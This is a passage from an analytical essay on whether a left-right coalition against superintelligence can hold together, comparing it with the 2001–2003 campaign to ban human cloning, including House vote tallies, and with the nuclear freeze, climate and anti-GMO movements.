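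Protest has leaned left too. Irreplaceable's page for an October 20, 2026 protest, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United and a group called Schools Drop ICE. None of the 18 is recognizably conservative. A conservative who wants to stop superintelligence might hesitate to march with a group that campaigns against immigration enforcement.

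Some on the far left object to the alliance itself. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacks Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon, whom it considers part of the "fascist right." The website is too small to split the alliance, but similar embarrassment led some members to leave an earlier one.

### A test on human cloning

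The argument from precedent came from the eight cases, so they can't also be used to test it. The campaign to ban human cloning in the early 2000s is a fairer test. Religious conservatives and some progressives wanted to outlaw the technology before anyone had used it to make a baby. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposed cloning from the left, noted that Sanders and Tom DeLay, the conservative Republican whip, both supported the ban in the House.

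The coalition wanted to ban both reproductive cloning and therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning. Both start by putting the nucleus of an ordinary cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. In reproductive cloning, the resulting embryo would grow in a womb and could become a baby. In therapeutic cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo, destroying it, in the hope of treating diseases such as Parkinson's.

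Members of the coalition against cloning had different reasons for opposing it. Abate (2001) reported in *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* that abortion opponents objected to creating and destroying embryos, while feminists feared that companies would turn women's eggs and wombs into commodities. Environmentalists worried most that the genetic enhancement of people might come next. Weiss (2002) pointed out in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows* that cloning and enhancement are different technologies, and that Congress could have banned enhancement without stopping cloning.

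The House passed the full ban on human cloning twice, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Beliefnet's *House votes to ban human cloning* (2001) gives the party split for the first vote, and Baptist Press gives it for the second.

| House vote | Total | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2001 | 265–162 | 63 of 206 | 200 of 219 | 61 |
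| February 27, 2003 | 241–155 | 42 of 181 | 198 of 214 | 69 |

The gap widened, but absences could explain much of the change. Democratic votes against the ban fell slightly, from 143 to 139, and 24 Democrats missed the second vote. The votes don't show that Democrats abandoned the ban because President George W. Bush endorsed it, since he already supported it before the first vote.

Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the full ban in the Senate, which never voted on it in that first Congress. Rival bills would have banned reproductive cloning but allowed research on cloned embryos. In June 2002 Brownback refused the Democrats' terms for a debate and tried instead to pass an amendment against patents on cloned humans, which failed 65 to 31, according to BioWorld. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2003 but still lacked the 60 votes needed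 to end debate, CBS News reported. They were also divided, because Orrin Hatch of Utah, who usually voted with abortion opponents, sponsored a rival bill.

Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning babies, and Weiss thought a ban on that alone would almost certainly pass. But supporters of the full ban considered the narrower bill worse than no law. The Catholic bishops' spokesman argued that letting scientists make embryos while forbidding anyone to implant them amounted to ordering the embryos killed. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* adds that Dianne Feinstein's version would have overridden stricter state laws. Each side could block the other's bill, and neither became law.

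States then divided in the same way. North Dakota, South Dakota and Arkansas banned both kinds of cloning, while California and New Jersey banned only reproductive cloning and protected research. Missouri's voters narrowly chose the second approach in 2006.

Support on the left was also weak. Jeremy Rifkin, a longtime critic of biotechnology, had gathered signatures for the full ban from 68 people, most of them on the left. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* found that several regretted signing or couldn't remember doing so. The historian Howard Zinn said, "I didn't really know the issues." Others took their names off a milder petition for a moratorium. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew after abortion opponents used it in their own campaign, and the political theorist Michael Walzer said it had brought signers too close to Brownback's position. The magazine favored research cloning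 and had reason to look for regrets, but it quoted the signers by name.

Someone arguing from precedent would have correctly predicted that the cloning coalition would not win a national ban, but for the wrong reason. Bush's endorsement did not visibly split the coalition in Congress. A substitute proposal stopped it by keeping the popular part of the ban and dropping the part that threatened medical research. The superintelligence alliance could face the same problem if supporters of a milder bill promise that it will stop AI from escaping human control while letting companies keep working on cures.

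Members of the two alliances also signed statements that left the details open. Conservatives wanted a permanent ban on cloning, while many progressives wanted a moratorium until the government had rules. Weiss asked what would end such a moratorium, and recalled a 1970s policy that allowed federal funding of embryo research only with the approval of a special ethics board. Without a board, the policy worked as a ban. Sanders's AI bill would similarly pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules, so a president could prolong the pause by never staffing the department, or end it quickly with weak rules.

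The comparison with cloning is limited because the companies trying to build superintelligence are among the richest in the world. By contrast, few people wanted to clone a baby and no major industry depended on it, so the failure to pass a federal ban had little visible effect.

### What other writers conclude from earlier movements

Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, doubted in spring 2026 that AI's opponents could form an effective coalition. Some fear human extinction, while others dismiss that fear as industry hype. Neighbors who defeat a data center may lose interest in AI afterward, and the developer may build elsewhere. Unions have won limits on AI in their contracts but have no single demand for Congress. AI safety groups and Sanders have backed opposing candidates in Democratic primaries.

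Some of those doubts now look too strong. In March, the newsletter's writer attended what it called the largest AI safety protest in US history, which drew about 200 people. Six months later Sanders, Bannon and national union leaders appeared at the same event, and in November voters rejected data centers across the country. But *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) still found the two men's proposals far apart, and that gap was the newsletter's main point.

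Climate politics is a less encouraging comparison. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a campaigner on inequality and emissions, describes the struggles over climate and AI as the public and experts against corporations and government. The campaigner considers a left-right split over AI almost inevitable and warns that progress against such opponents is slow at best. European protests against genetically modified crops were more successful. A participant in the online discussion *Efficacy of AI activism* credits national governments that responded to public opinion and the Green parties that sat in some of them. The same participant was pessimistic about an AI pause because it had few political allies among elites, though it has since gained more outside the White House.

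The nuclear freeze campaign is the most popular model for a movement against AI. Lovely (2026) argues in *Freeze AI!* that AI's opponents should copy its simple demand and its effort to educate people far beyond the peace movement. The freeze's popularity is good evidence that a simple demand can attract voters from both parties, but weaker evidence that such a demand will become law, since the freeze never did.

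The conservative reply, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." This is an objection to the policy and gives little evidence about whether a similar coalition could hold together. Still, many conservatives remember the freeze as a campaign against Reagan, so an AI movement that adopts its name may put off the people it most needs to recruit.

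Others think nuclear comparisons are misleading in general. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are misdirecting AI policy. One obvious problem is that an AI model is a file anyone can copy, so satellites can't count models the way they could count missile silos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US offer to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. One lesson is that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which counts against Bannon's plan to cut China off first.

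The review also finds that new technologies can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most such proposals fail. If an AI disaster created such an opening, the alliance might need to stay together for only a few months to pass a ban, but keeping the ban in force would take much longer.
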